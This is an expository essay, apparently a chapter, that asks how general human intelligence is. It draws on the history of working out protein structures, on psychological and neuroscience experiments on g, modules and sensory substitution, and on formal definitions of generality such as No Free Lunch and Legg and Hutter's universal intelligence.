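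In 1948, bored and recovering from a cold, Pauling drew a chain on a piece of paper and began folding it. He ignored the differences between amino acids and gave every link the same turn. He remembered from a mathematics course 25 years earlier that repeating one turn and one shift always produces a helix. He then looked for a helix in which hydrogen bonds, weak attractions between particular atoms, could hold each turn to the next. One that worked was the alpha helix, with about 3.7 amino acids per turn. But each turn was 5.4 ångströms long rather than 5.1, which would put the spot on the film described earlier two millimetres from its observed position. Pauling kept his model anyway. He and Crick later independently worked out that the helices in keratin coil slightly as they pack together, which accounts for the difference.

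Pauling, Robert Corey and Herman Branson published the helix in *The Structure of Proteins* (1951). Bragg, Perutz and their colleague John Kendrew had proposed about 20 structures for keratin the year before, all of them wrong because they had not accounted for the links being flat. Dunitz points out in *Pauling's Left-Handed α-Helix* (2001) that the 1951 drawing is a mirror image of the helix in real proteins. Pauling had not learned from his model-building which way the helix should turn.

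This is probably the nearest anyone came in these decades to working out a protein's shape by thought. Even so, it took years of measurements on small molecules, and it succeeded because a helix, unlike the full structure of most proteins, repeats, so working out one turn was enough to work out the rest.

### Myoglobin and its irregular shape

Kendrew chose myoglobin, which holds oxygen in muscle, because it is small and crystallises easily. In his Nobel lecture, *Myoglobin and the structure of proteins* (1962), he says that his group searched the animal kingdom for myoglobin that formed good crystals before settling on the sperm whale's. They then tried several hundred heavy-atom compounds to find the few that attached in the right way.

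The complete pattern had at least 25,000 spots, too many for any computer in 1955, so they began with the 400 nearest the centre. Spots further out carry finer detail, and doubling the resolution takes eight times as many spots because the full pattern is three-dimensional. The first 400 gave a resolution of 6 ångströms, enough to tell one stretch of chain from the next but not to separate atoms. An early Cambridge computer, EDSAC I, added up the ripples. The group drew the results as contour lines on transparent sheets and stacked them into a block they could look into. The block contained rods of high density joined end to end, and a flat disc that held the iron atom. In 1958 they published a model of the chain, which Kendrew had made in plasticine and propped up on sticks.

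The shape surprised them because the rods ran at odd angles and the molecule had no symmetry. In a passage that the chemistry department at UW–Eau Claire quotes, Kendrew said that it lacked "the kind of regularities which one instinctively anticipates" and was more complicated than any theory had predicted. This is an example of inductive bias, the assumptions that make a learner prefer some patterns before it has seen the data. Expecting regularity had helped Pauling find the helix, but it misled people about the shape of whole proteins. They could still recognise an irregular protein once they had the map.

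By 1959 Kendrew's team had used nearly 10,000 spots and reached a resolution of 2 ångströms. They had to measure the darkness of about a quarter of a million marks on film, which Kendrew said he would not care to do a second time. EDSAC II then ran for 12 hours to produce the map. The rods now appeared as hollow cylinders that matched Pauling's helix to within the errors of measurement. Pauling had found the shape by folding paper, and other people had now found it in a molecule they measured with X-rays. Hacking thought it would be preposterous for this kind of agreement to be a coincidence.

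A density map doesn't identify the atoms, so people have to decide which atoms go where. At 2 ångströms neighbouring atoms blur together, and Kendrew's group identified amino acids by the shapes of the lumps sticking out from the chain. They graded each identification from 5 (complete confidence) down to 1 (a guess). Meanwhile the chemist Allen Edmundson was working out myoglobin's sequence by breaking it into fragments, and comparing his results with theirs corrected mistakes in both. To fit the atoms, the group set up many steel rods, marked the density on them with coloured clips, and built a skeletal model of the molecule among them.

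To improve the model, they computed the phases that the atoms already in place would produce, then drew a new map from those phases and the measured brightnesses. Atoms missing from the model showed up as faint "ghosts", so they added those atoms and repeated the process. By the end of 1962 they had included 925 of the molecule's 1,260 atoms, not counting hydrogen. Crystallographers still fit models partly by eye. Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, warn that many published structures contain errors, a few of them egregious, so "exact" here means exact for most atoms in a good structure.

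### Pictures that people can read

The myoglobin model represented nearly 2,600 atoms, including hydrogen. In *From wireframes to immersive reality* (2026), Leitão and Enguita say that it was nearly impossible to see the overall fold without omitting the atomic detail. The artist Irving Geis needed almost six months to turn the model into one illustration for a magazine in 1961.

Jane Richardson, who had begun as a technician in a chemistry laboratory, found a more general solution. She and David Richardson had built a brass model of an enzyme but could not show clearly how its chain ran. Anfinsen, a biochemist who studied the same enzyme, suggested tying plastic tubing along the chain, filling it with fluorescent dye and looking at it under ultraviolet light, so that only the path glowed. He later persuaded her to draw and classify every known protein structure. She spent a year developing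 a style, with coiled ribbons for helices, broad arrows for the strands of beta sheets and thin ropes for everything else (Richardson, Richardson and Goodsell, 2021, *Seeing the PDB*). She also corrected for illusions caused by having two eyes, such as seeming to see both sides of an edge-on ribbon at once.

She published drawings of 75 structures in 1981. Before then, biologists had no standard way to compare one protein with another, according to *The evolving landscape of molecular visualization* (Torrez, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Her ribbon drawings leave out nearly all the atoms, and no instrument, however powerful, would show a protein that looked like a ribbon. The drawings work because they turn a list of coordinates into a path through space, which human vision is good at following.

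Over the same period, model-building moved to screens. By 1968 Cyrus Levinthal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had displayed proteins as glowing lines on a screen, kept turning to give an impression of depth. That year Fred Richards used a half-silvered mirror to make a brass model appear to float inside a stack of contour sheets, so that a crystallographer could bend the wires to follow the density. In the 1970s the Richardsons used a computer at the University of North Carolina to fit the enzyme superoxide dismutase to its map, the first time crystallographers had built a protein model on a screen before making a physical one. Alwyn Jones's program FRODO (1978) spread this way of working to other laboratories, and by the early 1990s a home computer could rotate a simple protein smoothly.

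### Predicting the shape from the sequence

Levinthal hoped to use his display to work out a protein's shape from its sequence, as well as to show known structures. He thought a chemist's insight and a computer's speed might together achieve this, but later called that hope "grossly over-optimistic". The crystallographers had never attempted to find a shape from a sequence alone, since they started from measurements of the folded molecule.

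The best evidence that prediction was possible came from Anfinsen's experiments on ribonuclease, an enzyme with 124 amino acids. Four chemical bridges, each between two sulphur atoms, help hold it in shape. Anfinsen's group broke the bridges and unfolded the chain with chemicals, and the enzyme stopped working. When they removed the chemicals and let the bridges form again, the chain folded back up and recovered nearly all its activity. Eight sulphur atoms can pair off in 105 ways, so chance would rarely have produced the right set. As a check, the group let the bridges form while the chain was still unfolded, and got a scrambled enzyme with about 1% of normal activity.

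Nothing else in the test tube could have determined the chain's shape, so the information had to be in the sequence. Kendrew said in his 1962 lecture that people should therefore one day be able to predict a structure from the sequence alone, and that crystallographers could then go out of business, "perhaps with a certain sense of relief". He didn't expect this soon. He had looked for rules in myoglobin, but the corners between its helices were all different, and he could not tell which of the many contacts between amino acids mattered. He knew better than anyone where the atoms were, but he had little idea why they were there, and could not even guess why so much of the molecule was helix.

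### Levinthal's count

Levinthal is better known for calculating that a protein's structure can't be predicted by trying every possible shape. A chain of 100 amino acids has 99 links, each with a rotatable bond on either side, which makes 198 angles. If each angle could take only three positions, the chain would have 3^198 possible shapes, or about 3 × 10^94, which is far too many to check one by one. Levinthal's own estimate in 1969 was much higher, at 10^300.

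A computer that tested a million million shapes every second would need about 3 × 10^82 seconds to try them all. A person who tested one shape a second would need about 3 × 10^94 seconds. The computer is 10^12 times faster, but the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so neither could finish a blind search. The number of shapes therefore doesn't show that human minds in particular are limited.

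Proteins themselves fold in seconds or less, so they can't be trying every shape either. The count wrongly assumes that no angle gives any information about the others and that a nearly correct shape is no better than a random one. Some stretches of chain favour a helix whatever the rest is doing, and amino acids that avoid water tend to gather in the middle, so a half-folded chain is already being pulled towards its final shape. If a chain of 100 amino acids consisted of ten pieces that each folded independently, each piece would have about 20 angles and 3.5 billion possible shapes. The same computer could test the shapes of all ten pieces, 35 billion in total, in about 0.035 seconds. Real pieces influence each other, so the true problem is much harder than this, but still much easier than testing 10^94 shapes.

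Modellers found several ways to avoid most of the search. One was to find a protein with a similar sequence and a known structure, use that structure as a template, and ignore every shape far from it. Perutz had found that such structures can be close even when the sequences differ at most positions, since each of haemoglobin's four chains folds almost exactly like myoglobin. The main weakness of using a template, according to *Homology modeling in the time of collective and artificial intelligence* (Hameduh, Haddad and colleagues, 2020), is that lining up the two sequences becomes unreliable when fewer than about 35% of their amino acids match. Another way, used by the program Rosetta, was to assemble a chain from fragments of known structures, each three or nine amino acids long.

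Crystallography avoids a search through possible shapes. Myoglobin's 1,260 atoms have 3,780 coordinates, and Kendrew's group had about 25,000 measurements from the crystal, more than six for each coordinate. Those measurements ruled out nearly all of the 10^94 shapes at once.

### CASP and its scores

Claims to have predicted a structure were hard to judge, because a researcher who already knows the answer can adjust a method until it comes out right. In 1994 a group of scientists started the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest that takes place every two years and drew about 35 participants the first time. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out, or soon will, but have not made public. Entrants submit their models before the structures are released, and independent assessors compare the two. Some of the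 proteins are harder to predict because they have no relative of known structure to serve as a template.

The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and finds the largest percentage of amino acids that it can bring within 1 ångström of their true positions. It uses the central carbon atom of each amino acid to measure the distance. It does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and averages the four percentages. A model with 30% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 50% within 2, 70% within 4 and 90% within 8 scores 60.

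An older measure, root-mean-square deviation, is the square root of the average squared error, so one bad stretch can outweigh everything else. If a model of 100 amino acids places 90 of them 1 ångström from their true positions and the other ten, in a loose tail, 20 ångströms away, its root-mean-square deviation is 6.4 ångströms, which looks poor, but its GDT_TS is 90. Assessors usually treat a GDT_TS of about 90 as comparable with an experimental structure. The score uses only one atom from each amino acid, so a model could score 90 and still have side chains in the wrong places, which would matter to someone designing a drug.

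Progress in the first dozen years was uneven. According to later notes to *The Anatomy and Taxonomy of Protein Structures*, the article that Richardson's ribbons first illustrated, prediction without a template sometimes came close but was "certainly not reliable or routine". By the end of 2006 the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists set up in 1971, held about 40,000 experimental structures. The first reliable program, AlphaFold 2, did not appear at CASP until 2020, some 60 years after Kendrew's group located most of the atoms in myoglobin. Someone arguing in 2006 that proteins were beyond human intelligence could not have pointed to a better intelligence for comparison. Machines could not reliably predict the structures either, and people could determine them if they had a good crystal.

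## What experiments show about general ability and new senses, 1904 to 2024

The people who worked out protein structures were specialists with long training and expensive equipment, so their success is weak evidence of what an ordinary mind can do. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested this more directly by checking whether people who do well on one kind of test also do well on others, sending unfamiliar data through the senses, and removing the cues people rely on when they learn something new.

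### What g measures

In *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman tested how finely children at an English village school could tell apart musical notes, shades and weights, and collected three ratings of their cleverness and common sense. He then calculated the correlation between each sense and each rating. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. All nine correlations were positive, with an average of 0.38.

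At a preparatory school, he compared marks in classics, French, English and mathematics, scores on a test of telling two notes apart by pitch, and a ranking for musical talent. Again every correlation was positive, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between the pitch test and musical talent. Oddly, musical talent correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with the pitch test.

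Spearman's explanation was that every test draws partly on something common to all of them, which psychologists now call g, and partly on something specific to that test. If so, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their correlations with g. Tests that correlate with g at 0.9 and 0.7, for example, should correlate with each other at 0.63. In a table that lists the tests from most to least dependent on g, the correlations should shrink along every row and down every column, and in Spearman's table they very nearly did.

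His most important group had only 22 pupils, and when he corrected for errors of measurement, one correlation came out at 1.04, which is impossible. But the basic pattern has held up. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, cite a 1993 analysis of more than 460 sets of results and report that g typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's scores.

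Psychologists still disagree about what g is. It could be a single mental resource, but Burkart and colleagues also describe a model in which children start with separate abilities that help each other grow. A child with a good memory might learn more words and then find reasoning easier. Scores on these abilities would then be correlated without any common cause. In their reply to Burkart and colleagues, *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call general intelligence a statistical abstraction rather than a trait of the mind.

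Whichever of them is right, g can't show that people are able to do every task. The formula for a correlation is

r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

where x is how far a person's score on one test lies from the average, y is the same for the other test, and Σ means adding up over everyone. Suppose a psychologist asks a thousand people to work out a protein's shape in their heads, and they all score zero. Then every x is zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero, which has no value. The psychologist would have to drop the test, and g would come out exactly as before. The same would happen with a task that everyone does perfectly. Test designers therefore choose questions that some people get right and others get wrong. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes a similar point about tests for animals, which designers keep within a narrow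 range of difficulty so that the scores vary.

So g describes how people differ from each other on tasks that at least some people can do. Mice have a g factor too. According to Burkart and colleagues, it accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation in how well they do on tasks such as learning mazes and telling smells apart. A mouse that is good at one of these tasks tends to be good at the others, but mice can still learn only a small range of things. Researchers have since reported something like a g factor in the scores of AI models.

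### Special-purpose and general-purpose minds

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that the human mind is largely a collection of special-purpose mechanisms, or modules, each of which evolved to solve a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly. In Fodor's strict sense, a module works quickly and automatically, and is unaffected by what the person knows from other sources. Optical illusions are the standard example, because two lines can still look unequal to a person who has measured them and found them equal.

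One of their arguments is that a purely general-purpose mind could not cope, because it would have to decide, usually in a hurry, which of countless facts were relevant and which of countless combinations of actions to try. Levinthal's count of possible shapes raised the same difficulty for proteins, which could never fold if they had to try every one. A mind, like a protein, needs something to rule out most possibilities in advance.

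Cosmides and Tooby's best-known experiments use a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are D, F, 3 and 7. People have to decide which cards to turn over to see whether any breaks the rule that a card with a D must have a 3 on its back. The answer is D and 7, but Cosmides and Tooby report that fewer than a quarter of people get it right. In another version, the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards are beer, cola, 25 and 16. The logic is the same, yet between 65% and 80% choose correctly (beer and 16). People also do well with unfamiliar rules about who may take a benefit, so familiarity isn't the whole explanation. They conclude that people have a mechanism for catching cheats.

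In 2002 Valerie Stone, Cosmides, Tooby and others described a patient with brain damage who solved 70% of puzzles about taking precautions but only 39% of those about cheating, while other people found the two about equally easy. *A Modular Mind?* lists such selective damage, along with the early development of some abilities, as the main human evidence for modules. But the cheating result came from one patient, and in 1995 Dan Sperber and colleagues had greatly improved people's scores on rules unrelated to cheating just by changing the wording and context. The card results may therefore have a more ordinary explanation than a module for detecting cheating.

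Howard Gardner's *Frames of Mind* (1983) divides the mind into seven intelligences, including language, music, space and control of the body. Gardner pointed to prodigies who excel at one thing, and to patients who lose one ability and keep the rest. Spearman's figures fit this theory poorly, since musical talent correlated with ability in Latin and Greek. In 2006 Beth Visser and colleagues gave 200 adults two tests for each of eight intelligences (Gardner had added one). Scores for language, logic and space depended heavily on g, while scores for bodily skill depended on it much less. Gardner therefore seems right about some physical abilities but mostly wrong about the abilities people use to study proteins.

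The case for general-purpose mechanisms starts from the fact that people solve new problems. Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald argue that natural selection can build a module only if the same situation keeps coming up. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, which describes their argument, gives the example of winter after winter killing the birds that fail to store food. Innovation deals with problems that have not come up before, so no module can have evolved to solve them. Crystallography is a clear case, because none of Kendrew's ancestors needed to interpret a pattern of X-ray spots.

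Burkart and colleagues add evidence from animals. Mice with a high g also did better on reasoning tests, such as working out the meaning of a new object by elimination, and training a mouse's working memory raised its g. The results for apes are less clear. One team gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children and found no single general factor in either group. Another team gave most of those tests to 99 chimpanzees and did find one. The first result is weak evidence against general intelligence in chimpanzees, since it would count equally against general intelligence in children.

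Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, object to this use of correlations, and they seem to be right. Good health or efficient nerve cells could improve a hundred separate modules at once, so their scores would rise and fall together.

Burkart and colleagues conclude that the mind is a mixture of general ability and inborn modules. Inborn preferences and the habit of copying others narrow what a general learner has to consider. With enough practice, a skill learned slowly can become as fast and effortless as an inborn module, as algebra does for a mathematician. A crystallographer who spots a helix in a density map at a glance presumably learned to through practice. Speed and ease therefore don't show that an ability is inborn, and some apparent modules in adults may be products of general learning. Better evidence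 would come from giving a brain data in a form its ancestors never received and seeing what it learned.

### New routes into the brain

In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues reported that blind people could learn to recognise objects through the skin of their backs. A television camera controlled a 20-by-20 grid of small vibrating points in the back of a dental chair. The points pressed a rough copy of the picture on to the skin. Participants first learned to tell straight lines from curved ones, then learned simple shapes, and after about an hour started on 25 everyday objects, such as a cup and a telephone. With more practice they recognised the objects faster and discovered for themselves that things look smaller when they are further away. They needed to aim the camera themselves before they began to notice objects in front of them rather than a tickling on their backs.

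The picture was very coarse. The chair had 400 points, while an optic nerve has about a million fibres. In 2001 Eliana Sampaio, Stéphane Maris and Bach-y-Rita measured how sharp such vision was, using a small grid of electrodes on the tongue. Untrained users averaged 20/860, which means that at 20 feet they could just make out a letter that someone with normal sight can read from 860 feet. Nine hours of training doubled the sharpness to about 20/430, which is still worse than 20/200, the threshold for legal blindness in the United States.

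These users were adults whose brains had developed normally. Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a more drastic change in newborn ferrets. They removed the usual input to the part of the brain that relays sound, and nerve fibres from the eyes grew into it instead. When the ferrets were adults, the area of cortex that normally handles hearing responded to light. It contained a map of the visual scene, and many of its cells responded best to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do.

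In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether such ferrets could use this cortex to see. They rewired only one side of the brain, then trained the animals through the normal side to go to one spout for a reward after a light and to another after a sound. When they showed lights that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets went to the spout for light. The rewired side could also distinguish stripes of different widths, though less finely than a normal visual pathway.

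This is strong evidence against the idea that each patch of cortex can process only one modality, at least early in life, but weaker evidence that cortex can learn from any data at all. Both experiments changed the route the data took but kept its spatial order. Neighbouring fibres from the ferrets' eyes still carried signals from neighbouring points in the scene, and the touch displays kept this order too. LeCun's thought experiment about a scrambled optic nerve removes it.

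Saskia Nagel, Peter König and colleagues at the University of Osnabrück tried to give people a sense that humans lack. In 2005 they described a belt with a compass and a ring of vibrators, in which the vibrator closest to north was always on. Four people wore it for six weeks. Two said their perception of space had changed, so that they felt where places lay instead of working it out from the buzzing, but the other two noticed no such change. Nine people wore a later version for seven weeks, and in 2016 the group again reported a changed sense of space, along with new ways of navigating. The samples are small and much of the evidence is self-reported, but it seems that at least some adults can make a new kind of data part of how they navigate.

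The belt's compass detects the magnetic field and the wearer's skin detects the buzzing, so the wearer still has no organ for magnetism. The belt also conveys only one direction at a time, whereas the positions of the atoms in Kendrew's myoglobin model come to 3,780 numbers. These experiments suggest that people can get around a missing sense quite easily when the data is simple or resembles what they already perceive, but the results provide little evidence about other kinds of data.

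### A game without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on such resemblances. In their game, the player moves a figure across platforms and up ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Players got no instructions about the goal, but most people can guess it from the pictures. The researchers then changed how things looked or worked but kept the underlying game the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

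| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks much like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
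| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are hidden | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for helped, but more basic assumptions mattered more. People expect anything that stands out from the background to be worth investigating, and things that look alike to behave alike. Without any of the visual cues, players took about 11 times as long and moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay, and many of those who played said the only way to finish was to memorise the game. The 20-minute average therefore probably overstates how well people did. Even in this version, gravity and the arrow keys were unchanged. When the researchers changed those too, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

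To check whether the altered games were simply harder to look at, the researchers trained a learning program on a smaller game with similar changes. Hiding the objects or their meanings made no significant difference to the program. It needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network is built on the assumption that they do. But the program was much slower than people to begin with. It needed about four million actions in this smaller game whether or not the pictures were meaningful, while people needed about 3,000 with meaningful pictures and 6,500 without.

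People therefore owe much of their speed to an inductive bias that suits a world of solid, visible objects. The bias can do harm in a world that doesn't fit it. In another of the study's games, a princess was in plain view and rewards were hidden in what looked like empty space. All 30 players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

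Players did finish the version with every visual cue hidden, so none of this shows that there are games people can't learn. The results do suggest one reason a protein sequence is so hard to read. Biologists write phenylalanine as F, leucine as L and arginine as R. The first two repel water and the third attracts it, but F looks no more like L than like R. For an untrained reader, this is like the version of the game in which things that behave alike don't look alike. Presenting the sequence so that similar amino acids look alike could restore that cue.

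### Listening to proteins

Martin, Meagher and Barker (2021), in *Using sound to understand protein sequence data*, turned protein sequences into tunes by giving each of the 20 amino acids its own pitch. The pitches run from phenylalanine, the most water-repellent, at the bottom to arginine at the top, a little over two octaves higher, so amino acids that interact with water in similar ways have similar pitches.

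Five researchers with long experience of biological sequences listened to a protein's 253 amino acids played as sound and looked for a stretch of eight that occurred four times in a row. They also had the sequence in print. All five said the sound helped, and one found it easier to notice a repeated sound than to look through the letters. They then listened to five related proteins at once and looked for three regions that all five had in common. All of them said the sound did not help with this task, and some found it unpleasant or lost their place. Members of a separate discussion group said they could recognise what they were hearing but soon forgot it.

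This evidence is weak because only five people took part, and the researchers showed them the answers before asking whether the sound had helped. The results still fit most people's experience of music, where a repeated phrase is easier to catch than five tunes played at once.

A larger project used sound to study how a protein folds. In *Hydrogen bonding heterogeneity correlates with protein folding transition state passage time* (2024), Scaletti, Samuel Russell and colleagues analysed a computer simulation of a protein with about 35 amino acids. The protein passed between its folded and unfolded states 28 times in 651 millionths of a second of simulated time. The team wanted to follow the hydrogen bonds during these passages, but so many formed and broke, within the protein and with the surrounding water, that they couldn't do so in an animation. Team member Martin Gruebele says in the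 University of Illinois' *By listening, scientists learn how a protein folds* (2024) that the picture looked like "a total random mess".

They therefore turned each new bond into a brief sound. The pitch depended on which amino acid was involved, and the sound's position between the left and right speakers depended on where that amino acid lay along the chain. Different types of bond had different overtones. With 16 amino acids and 21 types of bond, there were 336 possible sounds. The group, which included musicians as well as chemists, met every week for four years to listen, argue and revise the sounds, according to its entry for the *2024 Sonification Awards*.

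They sorted the 28 passages into three kinds by listening. In the fast ones, which they named Highway, the protein mostly formed bonds that belong in its folded shape. In the slow ones, named Meander, it formed many bonds that don't belong there. They called the rest Ambiguous. The fastest Highway passage took about 19 billionths of a second and the slowest Meander about 180. But in the quickest unfolding, one of the wrong bonds seemed to speed the protein up, perhaps by breaking a bond that had been holding it together.

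The team then wrote a program that reproduced their classification from the bond data, and a separate analysis, based on the protein's overall size and exposed surface, sorted the passages in much the same way. They are therefore very unlikely to have imagined the pattern. It is less certain that they needed to hear it. They say they would never have written the program if the sounds had not drawn their attention to the pattern, but they didn't compare listeners with a similar group who spent four years looking at pictures. Two team members also develop the sound software the project used.

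Translating data in this way can do much to overcome the sensory limit, because it lets people apply an ability they already have, such as following several sounds at once, to events that no human sense registers. But something else has to collect or compute the data first. Scaletti and colleagues could listen to hydrogen bonds only because a computer had already calculated the movements of the atoms. *Auditory Analytics* (2025), a later account of this kind of listening, warns that any one way of presenting data, whether as sound, pictures or mathematics, is incomplete.

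Translation helps much less with the processing limit. A protein sequence played as a tune contains no more information about the protein's shape than the same sequence in letters, so the listener still has to work the shape out. Presenting the data well can make some patterns easier to notice, but a person can take in only so much at once. Even with one of the smallest proteins studied, Scaletti and colleagues followed the bonds of fewer than half of its amino acids.

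## Attempts to define generality exactly, 1976 to 2021

Experiments can show what people learn easily and what they fail to learn, but they can't settle whether people are general intelligences until someone decides which tasks count and how much. AI researchers have tried to decide this since the 1970s, at first by using people as the standard and later with mathematical definitions that don't refer to people.

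### Newell and Simon's human standard

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a machine needs the ability to store and rearrange symbols for "general intelligent action", and that a large enough machine of this kind, properly organised, could achieve it. They defined the phrase by comparison with people, as "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". They meant the ability, in any real situation, to behave in a way that suits one's own ends and the demands of the environment, "within some limits of speed and complexity".

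If human scope is the standard, people are general by definition and cannot fail the test. Newell and Simon had good reason to choose this standard. They wanted a short, bold hypothesis that evidence could overturn, like the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and for that they needed a target that everyone agreed was real. The choice also spared them from listing every task that a general intelligence should manage. Many later definitions of AGI also use human scope as the standard.

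Nobody can use Newell and Simon's definition to find out how general people are, because it takes people as the standard. A mind that could read a protein's shape from its sequence but could not follow a conversation would count as less general than a person only because of that choice of standard.

Newell and Simon's longer wording, about suiting one's ends in any real situation, doesn't mention people, so people could in principle fail it. They arguably pass in the case of proteins, because a biochemist who can't compute a protein's shape can grow a crystal to help determine it. The failure to compute the shape mentally would then fall under the limits of speed and complexity that the definition allows. But Newell and Simon didn't say how tight those limits could be before a system stopped being general, so a critic can't use their definition to prove that this failure is too large to excuse.

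### The No Free Lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that all learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

Suppose a learner has to work out a hidden rule that assigns yes or no to strings of three bits. There are eight strings, from 000 to 111, and a rule can assign either answer to each, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. The learner sees the correct answers for seven strings: no for the four that begin with 0, and yes for 100, 101 and 110. Two of the 256 rules fit these examples, one that assigns yes to 111 and one that assigns no. If all 256 rules were equally likely at the start, these two are still equally likely, so the learner has learned nothing about 111 from the seven examples. Most people would nevertheless guess yes, because the rule seems to be "yes if the first bit is 1".

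The same thing happens whatever the first seven answers are. Across all 256 rules, a learner that continues the obvious pattern gets the last string right 128 times, and so does a learner that always predicts the opposite.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the general result that every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right on average over all yes-or-no problems. Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem in 1997 for methods that search for the best of many options. In another version, every learner does badly on some task that a different learner does perfectly.

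If a general intelligence must beat chance on average across all possible rules, the theorems imply that none can exist. LeCun later based an argument against human generality on a similar count of possible rules. But the theorems apply equally to every learner, so they can't show that people are more specialised than anything else.

Goldblum and colleagues reply that real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible rules. They measure the difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces given data. A very short program can print a million zeros. For a million coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the list of results, because the results have no pattern to exploit. At most about one random string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. An average over all possible rules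 is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, which no learner could predict.

Goldblum and colleagues then turned to real data. They compressed the correct answers in a range of datasets, including collections of photographs, to well below the size that random answers would need. They also arranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, as pixels and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks learned to predict the answers even though neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The researchers attribute this to an inductive bias towards simple patterns, which suits many kinds of real data. They conclude that one flexible learner with this bias can do well on a wide range of problems. In the three-bit case, the same bias favours "yes if the first bit is 1" over the same rule with an exception for 111.

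People collected their datasets, presumably in the hope of finding a pattern, so the datasets may make the world look more orderly than it is. Still, protein structure is clearly orderly. If the rule that links sequence to shape had been chosen at random, two chains with different sequences would have unrelated shapes, but haemoglobin and myoglobin have different sequences and similar shapes. There is a pattern to learn, so No Free Lunch doesn't excuse people's failure to see it.

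### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Wolpert's average gives every possible problem the same weight. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave simple problems more weight than complicated ones. They started from dozens of existing definitions of intelligence, which they summarised as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned each part of that phrase into mathematics:

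Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, which is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. It can be a program or a person pressing keys.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could describe, including ones with an element of chance, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1.
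- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in bits.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there, a number from 0 to 1.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a game with two buttons, up and down. The agent earns a reward each time it switches buttons. The available reward halves every round, so an agent that takes several rounds to spot the pattern misses most of the total.

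Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits 1/1,048,576, so a perfect result in the simpler one adds about a thousand times as much to the score. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has very low universal intelligence, because it does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all the others. A crude program that remembers which actions have led to rewards after each observation would score higher. No Free Lunch doesn't apply to this measure, because the weights are unequal.

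Legg and Hutter expected a person to do well in the simplest environments but didn't know how a person would do in the rest. They considered the human brain "quite specialized" because much of it processes signals from the senses, and they wondered whether some learning programs might score about as well as a person. The video game experiments suggest why they might. Familiar keys, ladders and solid objects helped the human players, but the environments in the formula are streams of symbols with none of these.

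On one of the broadest definitions of intelligence ever proposed, the argument from proteins has almost no force, because failing to predict their structures would hardly affect a person's score. An environment could test this ability by presenting a sequence and giving a reward for the right coordinates. The program that describes the environment must include some way to determine which coordinates are right. If the shortest such program had 10,000 bits, the environment's weight would be about 1 in 10^3,010, and a person who failed completely could lose no more than that.

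By the same arithmetic, an agent also gets almost no credit for chess, medicine or conversation. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises this as a general problem with the measure. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on how it does in the rest.

The score also depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that can change which of two agents scores higher. In a language with a one-word command for folding amino acid chains, protein environments would be simple, and failing at them would lower an agent's score considerably. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple languages to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but they admitted that nobody had found an elegant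 solution. Although people are not part of the formula, someone has to choose the language, and that choice affects which tasks count most.

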